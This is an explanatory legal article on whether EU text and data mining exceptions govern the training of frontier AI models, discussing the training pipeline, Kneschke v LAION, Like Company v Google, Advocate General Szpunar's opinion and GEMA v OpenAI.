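# Can text and data mining law constrain the training of frontier AI models?

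## What is text and data mining, and why does copyright reach it?

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A pharmacologist might run a program over a hundred thousand journal articles to find drugs and side effects mentioned in the same sentences. A bank might scan the news for signs that a borrower is in trouble. In both cases the computer has to copy the material before it can analyse it, and copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying. In 2019 the European Union added two exceptions for TDM to its copyright law. One lets research organisations and heritage institutions copy works for TDM. The other lets anyone do so, including companies, unless the rightholder (the author, publisher or other owner of the rights) has opted out.

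Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now rely on the second exception to train their models in Europe. If enough rightholders opt out, developers may have to pay for text or do without it, so this rather technical provision could slow AI development. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It is harder to tell whether doing without the text would hold back such a model than whether it would cost the developer money.

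### From web page to weights

On 21 July 2023 balatonkornyeke.hu, a Hungarian site about Lake Balaton, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to introduce freshwater dolphins into an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article and the lawsuit that its publisher, Like Company, later brought against Google over the Gemini chatbot. Nothing in the case shows that Google trained a model on the article. The article is still a useful example because it is an ordinary web page, free to read and funded by advertisements, and developers get much of their training text from pages like it.

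A crawler is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages. It may first check robots.txt, the file in which a site's operator sets out what crawlers may fetch. It then requests the page as a browser would and saves what the server sends back, which is the first copy. Some developers start instead from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, so there are two copies at the outset, one in the archive and one in the developer's download. The developer keeps the raw pages in bulk storage, usually with duplicates in case a disk fails, and each duplicate is also a copy.

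Most of a raw web page is menus, advertisements and code. A cleaning program extracts the article's text and writes it to a new file, which makes another copy. Further programs remove duplicates, spam, pages in unwanted languages and text that scores badly on some measure of quality. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the European Union law that contains the two TDM exceptions, gives a similar step as its example of mining that involves a reproduction, namely normalising the data, or putting them into a uniform format. The developer has therefore copied even the articles that are filtered out before they reach the model.

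Next a program converts the text into tokens, which are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a language model takes in, and represents each one as a number. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) explains that a neural network is a mathematical function, so text has to become numbers before the network can process it. A lookup table will usually turn the numbers back into the article, so the resulting file is in substance a copy in another notation. Whether the law counts the conversion as a separate reproduction is less certain. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker leaves that open in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), but notes that a program must copy the text at least temporarily to break it up.

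During training, the computer loads batches of these token sequences into memory. For each position in the article, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more likely. If the article (in translation) runs "Kozsó wants to introduce freshwater dolphins", one adjustment raises the probability of "dolphins" after the words that precede it. Training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. The same happens across a vast number of other texts, and a developer may run a good text through the process several times, with each pass putting another short-lived copy into memory.

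The weights that remain after training contain no file of the dolphin article. But models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Some scholars think the model itself may therefore be a copy, and Hacker's Verfassungsblog article treats this view as reasonable. In the Like Company case, Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. (An Advocate General is an independent adviser to the EU's highest court.) This separation is sensible because a developer could win the argument about the weights and still have to justify every earlier copy.

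### Why the copies matter

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction of their works. The right covers "temporary or permanent" copies, in any form, of all or part of a work. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about a Danish media-monitoring service, the Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract can be a reproduction if the words express the author's own intellectual creation. There is little doubt that the crawled page, the stored duplicates and the cleaned text meet that standard, and the copies in memory very probably do too.

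Copyright does not protect facts. Anyone may report that Kozsó wants dolphins, and nobody needs permission under copyright to mine mere facts or data, as recital 9 of the 2019 directive confirms. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a directive's articles.) A common objection is therefore that a model extracts statistical patterns from articles, and that a person who learned to write by reading newspapers would owe the newspapers nothing. Hacker rejects the comparison with reading a book because a person can read without making a copy, whereas training has to copy the text first. That copy is a reproduction whatever its purpose, which matters only when a court asks whether an exception applies. This seems right as a statement of current law, and the objection works better as an argument for a generous exception.

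The US Copyright Office takes much the same view of the copying. It concluded that building a dataset and training on it both involve the reproduction right, as quoted in Rosati's *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* (2025). Deleting the data when training ends makes no difference to the Office's infringement analysis, according to a law firm's summary, Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

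So a developer that copies in Europe needs a licence or an exception. The 2001 directive allows temporary copies, but only if they are transient or incidental and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Their sole purpose must be to enable a network transmission or a lawful use, and they must have no independent economic significance. Copies in memory during training might meet some of these conditions. A cleaned dataset that a company keeps for years and reuses for each new model could hardly do so. Rosati reports general agreement that the exception is a poor fit for AI training.

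### Articles 3 and 4

The European Union's 2019 directive defines TDM broadly, as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Articles 3 and 4 each permit copying for TDM, but on different terms.

| | Article 3 (research exception) | Article 4 (general exception) |
|---|---|---|
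| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Opt-out | None | Yes, if the rightholder expressly reserves the rights in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for public online content |
| How long copies may be kept | For scientific research, including verification of results, with appropriate security | As long as necessary for TDM |
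| Lawful access | The copier must have lawful access to the work | The work must be lawfully accessible |

Lawful access means that the copier was entitled to reach the work. Access through a subscription counts, and so does access to a work that is freely available online, so the dolphin article meets this condition either way. Machine-readable means in a form that automated software can detect and act on, though lawyers disagree about which forms qualify.

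Article 7 makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict the research exception in Article 3, but not if they contradict the general exception in Article 4. A publisher's licence can therefore forbid mining by a company but not by a university that qualifies under Article 3. Only Article 4 covers the copying of computer programs, so even a university that wants to mine program code has to use the general exception and respect any opt-outs.

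Much of the design reflects how mining would affect rightholders' income. The legislators judged that mining by research bodies would do rightholders minimal harm, so they told member states not to provide compensation for it. They wanted rightholders to remain able to sell licences to everyone else, so they let them opt their works out of the general exception and charge for permission to mine them.

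Both exceptions are also subject to the three-step test, a rule from the international copyright treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The pharmacologist's program passes easily, since nobody reads its table of side effects in place of the journals. A chatbot that lets users skip the news site is harder to reconcile with the second and third conditions. Hacker concedes that this kind of commercial competition could be a reason to read Article 4 narrowly, but he would prefer to address it with a new scheme for paying creators.

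### How a 2019 rule came to govern model training

The European Commission's original 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. Rosati recounts that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then proposed a second exception that each state could choose to adopt and that let rightholders reserve their works. The final text required every state to adopt it. In Recital 18, the legislators expected public and private bodies to use it when analysing large amounts of data for government services, complex business decisions and developing new applications or technologies.

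Large generative models were not yet commercially significant when the directive was adopted. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017, but Hacker thinks the legislators probably did not specifically consider it. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, three and a half years after the directive.

Article 4 became the main legal basis for training largely because the alternatives fit badly. An ordinary company acting for itself cannot rely on Article 3, and the exception for temporary copies is too narrow. Negotiating separate licences for millions of web pages would be slow and expensive, and might not always be possible. Article 4 requires no payment and allows mining unless the rightholder opts out. The EU's 2024 AI Act then built on Article 4. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models,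 a legal category that includes frontier models, to have a policy for identifying and complying with opt-outs under the 2019 directive (Kochetkov, 2025, *Who Owns the Knowledge?*). This duty suggests that the exception is relevant to training.

It is not conclusive, though. Rosati argues that training may include TDM but also involves more than that, which would leave some of the copies outside the exception. In February 2026 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee wrote in the *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that the legal conditions for training still needed clarification. Advocate General Szpunar has since advised, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), that Article 4 generally permits training, but his opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

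European law lists its exceptions in advance, each with its own conditions, and copying that fits none of them needs a licence. American law relies on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case using four factors, so a developer there does not know whether its copying was lawful until a court rules. Some lower courts have begun to do so.

### Two senses of leverage

Leverage over AI training can mean the power to obtain payment or terms. A publisher that can lawfully refuse permission is in a position to sell it, though even this is open to doubt. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found.

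Leverage can also mean the power to slow or stop training, so that a frontier model arrives later, is less capable or never gets built. A publisher may be well placed to obtain licence fees but have no power to slow or stop training. A developer that buys a licence to a newspaper's archive can train on it, so the purchase does not make its model less capable. The fee slows training only if it is large enough to change what the developer does, for instance by leaving less money for computing.

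For opt-outs to slow or stop the training of a frontier model, five things have to hold together:

1. The law applies. European copyright law governs the copying, and the developer depends on the general exception to make it lawful.
2. The opt-out is valid. The rightholder has reserved the rights in a form that courts accept.
3. The opt-out is widely used. A few thousand sites make little difference to a dataset drawn from the whole web, unless they hold something rare.
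4. Developers obey the opt-out, or a court or regulator makes them.
5. The lost data matters. The model is worse without it, and the developer cannot make up the difference from other sources.

If any link in this chain fails, text and data mining law does not constrain frontier training. For example, courts could uphold every opt-out in Europe without changing frontier training, if the remaining text works equally well. The first link is unusual because its failure would strengthen rightholders. If the Court of Justice decided that the general exception does not cover generative training at all, developers copying in Europe would need a licence or some other exception for every protected work, whether or not anyone had opted out.

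It is easier to make AI developers pay for copying than to slow them down. A single newspaper with a valid opt-out and proof of copying has a claim, even if other sites don't opt out and its articles add little to the model. Rising licence fees are therefore weak evidence that copyright is slowing development.

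## Can a frontier developer use the research exception?

Article 3, the research exception, has no opt-out, so a developer that could copy under it would not need the general exception. How far opt-outs can constrain training therefore depends partly on who can use Article 3. A company acting for itself cannot, but universities and non-profits can, and companies often benefit from their work.

### Who qualifies

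The 2019 directive defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or any other entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that also involves research. Hospitals that carry out research can qualify. The entity must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Public funding often indicates such a mission.

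Article 3 separately covers heritage institutions, which matters for smaller languages. A national library may hold most works published in Estonian, for example, while a commercial developer may not expect to earn back the cost of a model that writes Estonian well.

As worded, the definition excludes an organisation only if a company both has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results. The recitals give shareholders and members as examples of who might have such influence. A drug company can therefore pay for a university project and receive the results when everyone else does. It can apparently even see them a month early, provided it doesn't control the university. The recitals are a little stricter about organisations that a company controls. They exclude those where control could lead to preferential access, so a company-owned institute would be wise to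 guarantee equal access in its statutes.

Suppose a university lab trains a language model on the journals its library subscribes to and on several million open web pages. The lab easily qualifies for the research exception, so neither the publishers' licence terms nor opt-outs on the web pages can stop the mining. The main doubt is whether training a generative model counts as TDM. Articles 3 and 4 share a definition of TDM, so if the Court of Justice decided that training falls outside it, the university would lose its exception and developers relying on Article 4 would lose theirs.

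The directive also lets a research organisation use private partners' technology and rely on them to carry out the mining, so the lab could train on a cloud company's chips and borrow its engineers. The copying must still serve the lab's own research.

A frontier developer's research division is much less likely to qualify, because it belongs to a company that exists to make a profit, even if that company is losing money. Moving the researchers into a separate non-profit institute would probably not help. The developer would control the institute and would presumably want to see its results before competitors did, and the definition excludes that combination.

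### Kneschke v LAION

The leading case on Article 3 concerns LAION, a German non-profit association with corporate backing, founded in July 2021, that publishes data for training AI. In the second half of that year, LAION took the web addresses and descriptions of images from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It kept the addresses and descriptions of those that matched and published them as a free table of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, with links instead of the images.

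One of the links led to a picture by Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from the website of a stock photo agency. The agency displayed the preview to everyone but required customers to buy a licence for the original, and its terms banned automated programs from accessing the site. Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to prohibit LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets.

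The court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. Its judgment, LG Hamburg (2024), rests on Section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3 in German law. The judges described scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. In their view, this includes a step aimed at gaining knowledge later, because much empirical work begins with collecting data. Building a dataset may not produce knowledge by itself, but LAION had published its dataset free of charge, making it available to researchers working on neural networks, and the court considered that enough. It did not need to decide whether LAION also trained its own models.

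Kneschke objected that commercial image generators had trained on the dataset. He named three, and LAION disputed two of them. The court thought commercial use of the dataset made no difference. It reasoned that research by a commercial company is still research, even though the company cannot claim the exception for itself. Whether LAION's own purpose was non-commercial depended on what LAION was doing, not on how it was organised or who funded it. LAION gave the dataset away, and nothing suggested that it was developing a product to sell.

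He also argued that companies had too much influence over the association. One AI company, whose name the published judgment omits, employed a co-founder of LAION as its head of machine learning operations and another LAION member as a research scientist. According to Kneschke, the company's founder had said in an interview that the company financed the dataset. LAION admitted receiving computing resources from the company early on, but denied receiving money. The court held that the two members' jobs did not give the company decisive influence, and pointed out that Kneschke had not alleged that it got preferential access.

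Kneschke's evidence of preferential access concerned a different company from his evidence of influence. In a September 2021 chat, a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because someone had contributed $5,000, and said this person should get the data even if the public could not have it yet. Kneschke said the person worked for a commercial AI provider. The court left open whether a promise of early access would count as preferential access, since it saw no sign that this provider had decisive influence over LAION. Kneschke had to prove both decisive influence and preferential access for the same company.

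This standard is hard for a photographer to meet, because a photographer will rarely see a non-profit's funding agreements or internal messages. It leaves companies considerable room to support dataset builders. But the court had little evidence before it, and a better documented case could turn out differently.

Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). The court held that creating the dataset was applied research because it was a methodical and verifiable procedure aimed at gaining knowledge later, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). Commercial providers could also use the dataset, but no private company had decisive influence over LAION. The court added that LAION's open-source approach inherently makes its results available to everyone, including companies, according to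 the picture industry association CEPIC's English version of a later court announcement, *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The court also allowed the copying under the general exception because it found that the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable.

Lawyers have described the scope of the appeal ruling differently. Freshfields' blog post *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) reports that the court also regarded the later use of the dataset for AI training as scientific research. Another legal blog, Technology's Legal Edge, stresses that the judges confined their reasoning on TDM to the comparison of images with descriptions, and left open whether training a generative model is TDM. Both accounts can be right, since an activity can be research without being TDM. Article 3 requires an activity to be both, so a university that trains a generative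 model cannot yet rely on the Hamburg ruling for the copies it makes during training.

The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (I ZR 281/25), which held a hearing on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that only the making of the dataset was at issue, as AFP reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined anything, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and each check involved one picture and one description. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. The German statute favours LAION because it defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works, but the EU directive does not contain those words. Koch said that his court must refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.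 The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may be a referral, which would delay a final judgment until the Court of Justice answers.

### Is it data laundering?

Critics call arrangements like this data laundering. A non-profit copies works under an exception that no company could use and publishes a dataset, and companies then train commercial products on it. The photographer can't refuse the copying or charge for it. This account of who benefits is fair, since LAION found and checked nearly six billion images and any company could use the results for free.

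A frontier developer generally cannot rely on a research organisation's exception, because it covers only the copies that the organisation itself makes. LAION's dataset contains links to pictures, not the pictures themselves. A company that wants to train on Kneschke's photograph has to download it, which is a new reproduction by someone who is not a research organisation. The company therefore needs a licence or the general exception. Under the general exception, a valid opt-out by the agency would bind the company, even though LAION was free to ignore it. Neither Hamburg ruling changes this. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* points out that the first decision concerned only the download, a preparatory step, and not the training of a model. *AI and Copyright* (2025), by the patent law firm Grünecker, takes a similar view of the appeal decision.

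Text datasets often contain the text itself. Article 3 lets the non-profit copy articles but not publish them, so it needs some other justification for offering them as a public download. The company that downloads the dataset copies every article in it. If the non-profit had no right to post the articles, the company may also fail the lawful access condition.

Critics can reply that a separate legal basis means little if nobody checks for one. A company working through a published list of links may never look at a photo agency's terms, and an author may never find out. This is a serious enforcement problem, but it would arise just as much if the company had compiled the list itself. Frontier developers can write their own crawlers and filters, so a free dataset probably matters more to small companies than to them. It saves them some engineering but doesn't give them any right to ignore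 an opt-out.

Laundering would work better with a finished model. If Article 3 covers model training, a university could train a model under it and publish the weights. A company could then download the weights without downloading any articles. If the weights contain no copies of the articles, the company would need no copyright exception to use them, and the opt-outs would have no effect.

This has limits too. In the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court held in November 2025 that texts memorised in a language model's parameters are reproductions (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). On that view, a company that copies such a model also copies the memorised texts. To train the model further on the original articles, the company would have to copy them itself and comply with Article 4.

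Article 3 is a poor way for a frontier developer to get a proprietary model, even by paying a friendly institute to train it. A developer spending such a large sum would normally expect both control over the design and a head start on its competitors, but it cannot have both. If it gave up the head start, its competitors would get the model on the same day. If it gave up control but kept early access, the exclusion might not apply, but the institute would still need to be doing scientific research for a non-commercial purpose. LAION met that requirement because it gave its dataset away. An institute building a product for one customer would have a much weaker case. A developer might still fund an openly released model for other reasons, such as pushing down a rival's prices.

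There is also a good reason not to take the exception away from the non-profit whenever companies reuse its work. Companies can read and use anything researchers publish openly. If commercial reuse meant losing the exception, a research body would have to keep its datasets secret or restrict who could use them, and other scientists would find its results harder to check.

Kneschke still receives no fee. The appeal court said this follows from the legislature's decision to exempt such uses from payment, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The legislature could change that. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht* (Ostendorff, 2025) examines whether open training datasets fall under Section 60d and proposes a reform that includes compensation. The laundering objection is more convincing as an argument for paying creators than as a claim that companies have found a way around opt-outs.

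### Would a new definition or a wider exception change this?

European law has given scientific research special treatment since at least 1992 without defining it. Stephen Wyber, who works on copyright policy for libraries, collects hints about its meaning in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more*. The 2019 directive says only that research covers the natural and human sciences. The 2001 copyright directive refers to non-commercial scientific research, which implies that research can also be commercial. But a recital in the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data sharing, excludes research a company conducts to develop, enhance or optimise its products or services.

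The European Commission has proposed a definition of scientific research as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The definition would be added to the General Data Protection Regulation, so it would not directly amend Article 3, but Wyber expects it to guide courts and future legislation. He cites LAION's status as one of the questions that make a definition urgent. Members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum have proposed amendments.

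The definition of scientific research matters more to bodies like LAION than to frontier developers. A narrow definition could exclude building datasets for others to use, which would undermine the Hamburg rulings. A broad one might cover a frontier developer's experiments, but Article 3 would still only permit copying by research organisations and heritage institutions.

The United Kingdom has no such requirement. Section 29A of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A scientist at a frontier developer could in principle use it for a non-commercial study, which Article 3 would not allow. But using the copy for any other purpose, or passing it on without the copyright owner's permission, is an infringement, so the developer could not reuse the scientist's dataset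 to train a commercial model.

Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its open licences, has asked the European Commission to clarify and broaden Article 3. Its *Key Issues* (2026), submitted to a Commission consultation, argues that uncertainty about Articles 3 and 4 harms public-interest research, including public-interest AI. Creative Commons wants research organisations to be able to share the datasets they have mined, so that others can reproduce their results. It also calls for a mandatory research exception across the EU that contracts and technical locks could not override. The exception would have no commercial restriction, so that public-private partnerships could use it.

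A right to share datasets would strengthen the laundering objection, because a non-profit could then hand over the articles themselves and not just the links. A company that downloaded them would still need its own legal basis, which removing the commercial restriction could provide. If the new exception required a university or similar body to lead the project, a frontier developer could take part only as a partner. Without that requirement, the developer's research division could copy opted-out works for its experiments, and courts would have to decide when a research model becomes a product. Creative Commons' submission lists key issues without draft wording and does not specify which version the organisation intends.

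## Does the general exception cover training a generative model?

A company that builds a model to sell gets little from the research exception, so its training in Europe depends mostly on Article 4. Some of its work, such as searching a billion web pages for spam, is plainly text and data mining. Lawyers disagree about whether the training itself counts, in which a model learns to write by predicting the next token of other people's text. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point.

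### The wording

The 2019 directive's broad definition of text and data mining is a strong argument for including training. Training is an automated analysis of text, and the finished weights reflect which tokens tend to follow which others in which contexts. These patterns are naturally described as correlations, which the directive gives as an example of what mining produces. The definition doesn't require a person to read the resulting information, and it doesn't limit what anyone does with it.

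The AI Act also suggests that the general exception covers training, since its duty to respect opt-outs under Article 4 would be odd if training never relied on that article. The Hamburg Regional Court used this argument in the LAION case when it suggested, without having to decide, that the exception covers building datasets for training. But a recital in the Act refers only to the use of mining techniques to retrieve and analyse content, which is consistent with the view that collecting and filtering web pages is mining but training on them is not.

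One objection is that training exploits an author's expression as well as the information in the work. In a 2024 study for the German authors' group Initiative Urheberrecht, law professor Tim Dornis and computer scientist Sebastian Stober argue that mining extracts what a text means, whereas generative training also takes in its syntax, the way the author arranged the words. Their technical description is right. When a model trains on the article about Kozsó's dolphins, it is scored on how well it predicts the journalist's exact words, and it gets no credit for a different sentence with the same meaning.

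The legal conclusion is less secure, because the directive's definition of text and data mining does not separate the analysis of meaning from the analysis of style. Scholars trying to identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet may use a computer to measure its sentence lengths and count how often it uses each conjunction. They are analysing expression and have little interest in the pamphlet's subject, but it would be strange to say that they are not mining text.

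Other critics focus on the purpose of training. The directive requires a technique that works "in order to generate information", but a developer aims to build a machine that writes. A paper published by the French Assemblée nationale puts AI training outside the exception and calls the directive unsuited to such uses of data. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* takes a middle position, close to Rosati's, that mining is relevant to training but is only part of it.

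Under this middle position, developers could use Article 4 to collect and clean web pages, but they would need a licence or another exception to load the same pages into memory for training. Article 4 lets them keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, so they could not reuse the files for training once the mining was finished. In practice, this might come close to a ban on unlicensed training.

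The wording of the definition of mining alone seems to favor including training. The strongest objection is that generative models compete with the works they learned from by writing their own news, stories and song lyrics. The definition doesn't mention competition, so this objection has to rely on the three-step test.

### Like Company v Google

*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including the Lake Balaton site that published the dolphin article. It sued Google Ireland in Budapest, alleging that the Gemini chatbot, originally called Bard, infringed its rights from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the 2019 directive created to let publishers control how internet services use their articles online. Rijo reports that Like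 Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright. Article 4 is an exception to both rights, so a ruling on training would still matter to authors.

The company's evidence was thin. An unknown user had asked Gemini to summarise the dolphin article in Hungarian, and the response included details that were not in the article. These were a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water (those dimensions give 1,875), and a claim that some critics feared for the dolphins and the environment.

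In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Two were whether the chatbot's answers reproduce a publisher's articles and whether they make the articles available to the public. The other two were whether training a language model on press articles involves reproducing them and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it.

Google denied that Gemini's answers reproduced the articles or made them available to the public. It argued that any reproduction would fall under either Article 4 or the older exception for temporary copies (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*).

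The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that takes no money or instructions from interested parties, urged the Court to be cautious. It called the reference "factually murky" and warned that the implications could be far-reaching. The concern is reasonable whichever side is right about mining, because the Court would be making a rule for a whole industry in a case where nobody had shown that Google trained on the publisher's articles.

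The Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges that hears the Court's most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026. The European Commission and several member states also presented arguments, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) criticises a line of questioning by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar at the hearing. The dichotomy is between copying works to train a model and the text the model produces, which lawyers usually treat as separate legal problems.

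In his Opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advises the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible because they are hypothetical. One reason is that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The other is that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, and the publishers' right covers only online uses. If the Court adopts the second reason, no press publisher could use that right against training. Publishers would have to rely on copyright in the articles, which often means showing that their journalists transferred it to them.

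Szpunar still answers the training questions, for completeness. He says Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train a language model. In his introduction, he warns that on the hypothetical matters he will sometimes give "a provisional view only", which he may refine in later cases.

The rest of the Opinion concerns retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a page to answer a user's question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar sees two ways this could infringe the publishers' right. The chatbot may have reached the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The dolphin summary, most of which Gemini had made up, does not appear to reuse the article's expression in this way.

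The judges are now deliberating. They had set no date for judgment when KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) appeared on 4 November, and the tracking site Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* also lists the case as under deliberation. The Court often follows its Advocates General, but if it follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will not decide whether Article 4 covers training. His view would remain persuasive but not binding, and the Court would have to decide the question in another case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice might refer the LAION dispute to the Court, but that dispute is about making a dataset, so a ruling could also leave the question of training open.

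### Szpunar's three steps

Szpunar interprets Article 4 according to its wording, context and purpose, and concludes that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading.

The first step requires that the exception be confined to a special case. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel held that an American exemption for playing broadcast music on business premises failed this step, partly because it covered most of the country's bars and restaurants. Article 4 could look just as broad, because any company can rely on it, whatever it is mining for. The argument for Szpunar's conclusion is that the exception allows only one kind of act, copying for analysis. It does not allow a developer to publish or sell the copies.

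The second step, whether the exception conflicts with the normal exploitation of works, is harder for developers. Schrepel's list of the Opinion's claims about the market includes the claim that a market for training licences already exists. If selling these licences is now a normal way to earn money from an archive, letting companies train for free takes sales away from publishers. But Szpunar also observes that copyright does not protect against competition as such. A chatbot that writes its own article about Lake Balaton may take some readers from Like Company without using anything the law protects.

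The opt-out helps to answer the licensing objection, because a newspaper that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights. But if millions of small sites have no practical way to opt out, or if developers ignore their opt-outs, Article 4 takes licensing income from rightholders without giving them a real choice, and the case for narrowing it becomes much stronger. Developers therefore have some interest in making opt-outs work.

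Under the third step, the exception must not unreasonably prejudice rightholders' legitimate interests. Szpunar accepts that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but the test forbids only unreasonable harm. He also points to the considerable cost of negotiating individual licences. If a developer wanted pages from ten million websites and spent €100 of staff time on each agreement, negotiations would cost a billion euros, excluding licence fees.

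This argument is convincing for small websites but much less so for large publishers, or for societies that license the works of thousands of authors under one contract. High negotiating costs make individual permission impractical, but they are also a reason to set a standard fee, so they do not show that training should be free. Szpunar acknowledges that a tariff may be preferable to separate deals when those costs are high.

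Schrepel mainly criticises the Opinion's evidence. He counts 34 claims about the market and finds that 18 cite no source, though he accepts that several of them are standard. The second and third steps both depend on the effect on rightholders' income, which is partly an empirical question, so a court with better figures on licensing or lost readers could apply the same test and reach a different result.

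Szpunar's permission also requires developers to respect valid opt-outs and have lawful access. As KIberblick summarises the second condition, developers may not take text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated books and papers), or circumvent technical protection.

The lawful access condition protects even authors who have never heard of an opt-out. If a novelist has reserved no rights, a company may copy her novel for training from a lawfully bought edition but not from a shadow library. This restriction matters because books are long, edited and often unavailable elsewhere online, but a developer can usually satisfy it by paying. At €10 each, a million books would cost €10 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. With web text, a crawler cannot easily tell whether someone has pasted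 a newspaper article into a forum without permission. The word "obviously" suggests that Szpunar would not hold such copies against the developer.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court had already found that the exception does not cover everything a model retains after training. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics, mostly word for word, in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (case 42 O 14139/24).

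OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that their weights only reflect what they have learned from the dataset as a whole. It also argued that users who ask for lyrics are responsible for the answers. The court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's output and found the texts too long and complex to have matched by chance. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics. It made no difference that they were stored only as numerical values, because the law protects against reproduction in any form.

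The court accepted that developers can rely on the mining exception to create a training corpus, as Wyczik acknowledges in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*. It reasoned that the exception exists because merely analysing works to extract information does not interfere with their owners' ability to exploit them. A memorised lyric does interfere, because it remains in the model after the analysis is over and users can obtain it without visiting a licensed lyrics site. In the court's view, retaining the work itself goes beyond extracting information, so the exception does not cover that copy. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because songwriters would then lose income and receive nothing in return.

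Wyczik thinks the court misunderstood the technology. He objects that the court treated incidental memorisation and the temporary copies required for training as infringing reproductions. He believes this stretches the concept of reproduction far beyond its intended scope and undermines the purpose of the text and data mining exceptions.

His point about reproduction is the weaker of the two. An MP3 file is also a series of numbers that produces nothing recognisable until a program decodes it, and nobody doubts that it is a copy of the song. The developer's intentions do not matter either, since someone can make a copy by accident. A model does differ from an MP3 file, which corresponds to one song, because nobody can point to the part of the model that contains "Atemlos". But if a short prompt reliably makes the model output the lyrics, it is hard to see why their location should matter.

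The objection about purpose is more serious, because if every large model memorises some of its training text, an exception that permits training but not memorisation may give developers little protection. The court answered that the risk of memorisation comes from the developer, so the developer should bear it. Whether that is fair depends on how much memorisation developers can prevent.

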